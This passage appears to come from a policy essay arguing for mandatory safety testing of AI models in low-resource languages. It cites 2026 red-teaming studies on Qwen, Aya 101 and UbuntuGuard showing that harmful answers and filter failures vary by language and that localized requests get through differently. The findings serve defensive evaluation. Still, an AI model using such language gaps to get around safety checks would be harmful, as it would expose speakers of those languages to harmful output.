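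Safety can also improve unevenly across languages. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of small Qwen models that handle both images and text. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 53.8% to 46.5% and then to 31.3%. But when the harmful part of a request was in the text, the gap between the rate for English and Chinese and the rate for eight other languages grew from 2.5 points to 7.0 and then 11.9. The rate for those eight languages still fell from 70.3% to 35.7%. They include French and German, so the study provides little evidence about languages with very few users.

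Better understanding of a language can also create new risks. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), an older model, Aya 101, gave harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, because it understood so little Yoruba. A successor that understood Yoruba better could give harmful answers more often until its safety training caught up.

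Models' handling of local harms is likely to improve the slowest. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters in African languages, found that larger models did much better than smaller ones. Yet misclassification rates ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja, and the study concludes that size can't fully replace safety data written by local experts. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic details in harmful requests with local ones, models failed about equally often on both versions, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. A developer that used only translated tests would have missed many of the local failures.

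The hope that better models will close the gap is therefore a reasonable argument against prescribing one kind of training, since developers may find cheaper ways to make a model safe in Yoruba, but it is a poor argument against requiring tests. If a new model is as safe in Yoruba as in English, the developer should have little trouble passing, and if it isn't, someone has to test it in Yoruba to find out.
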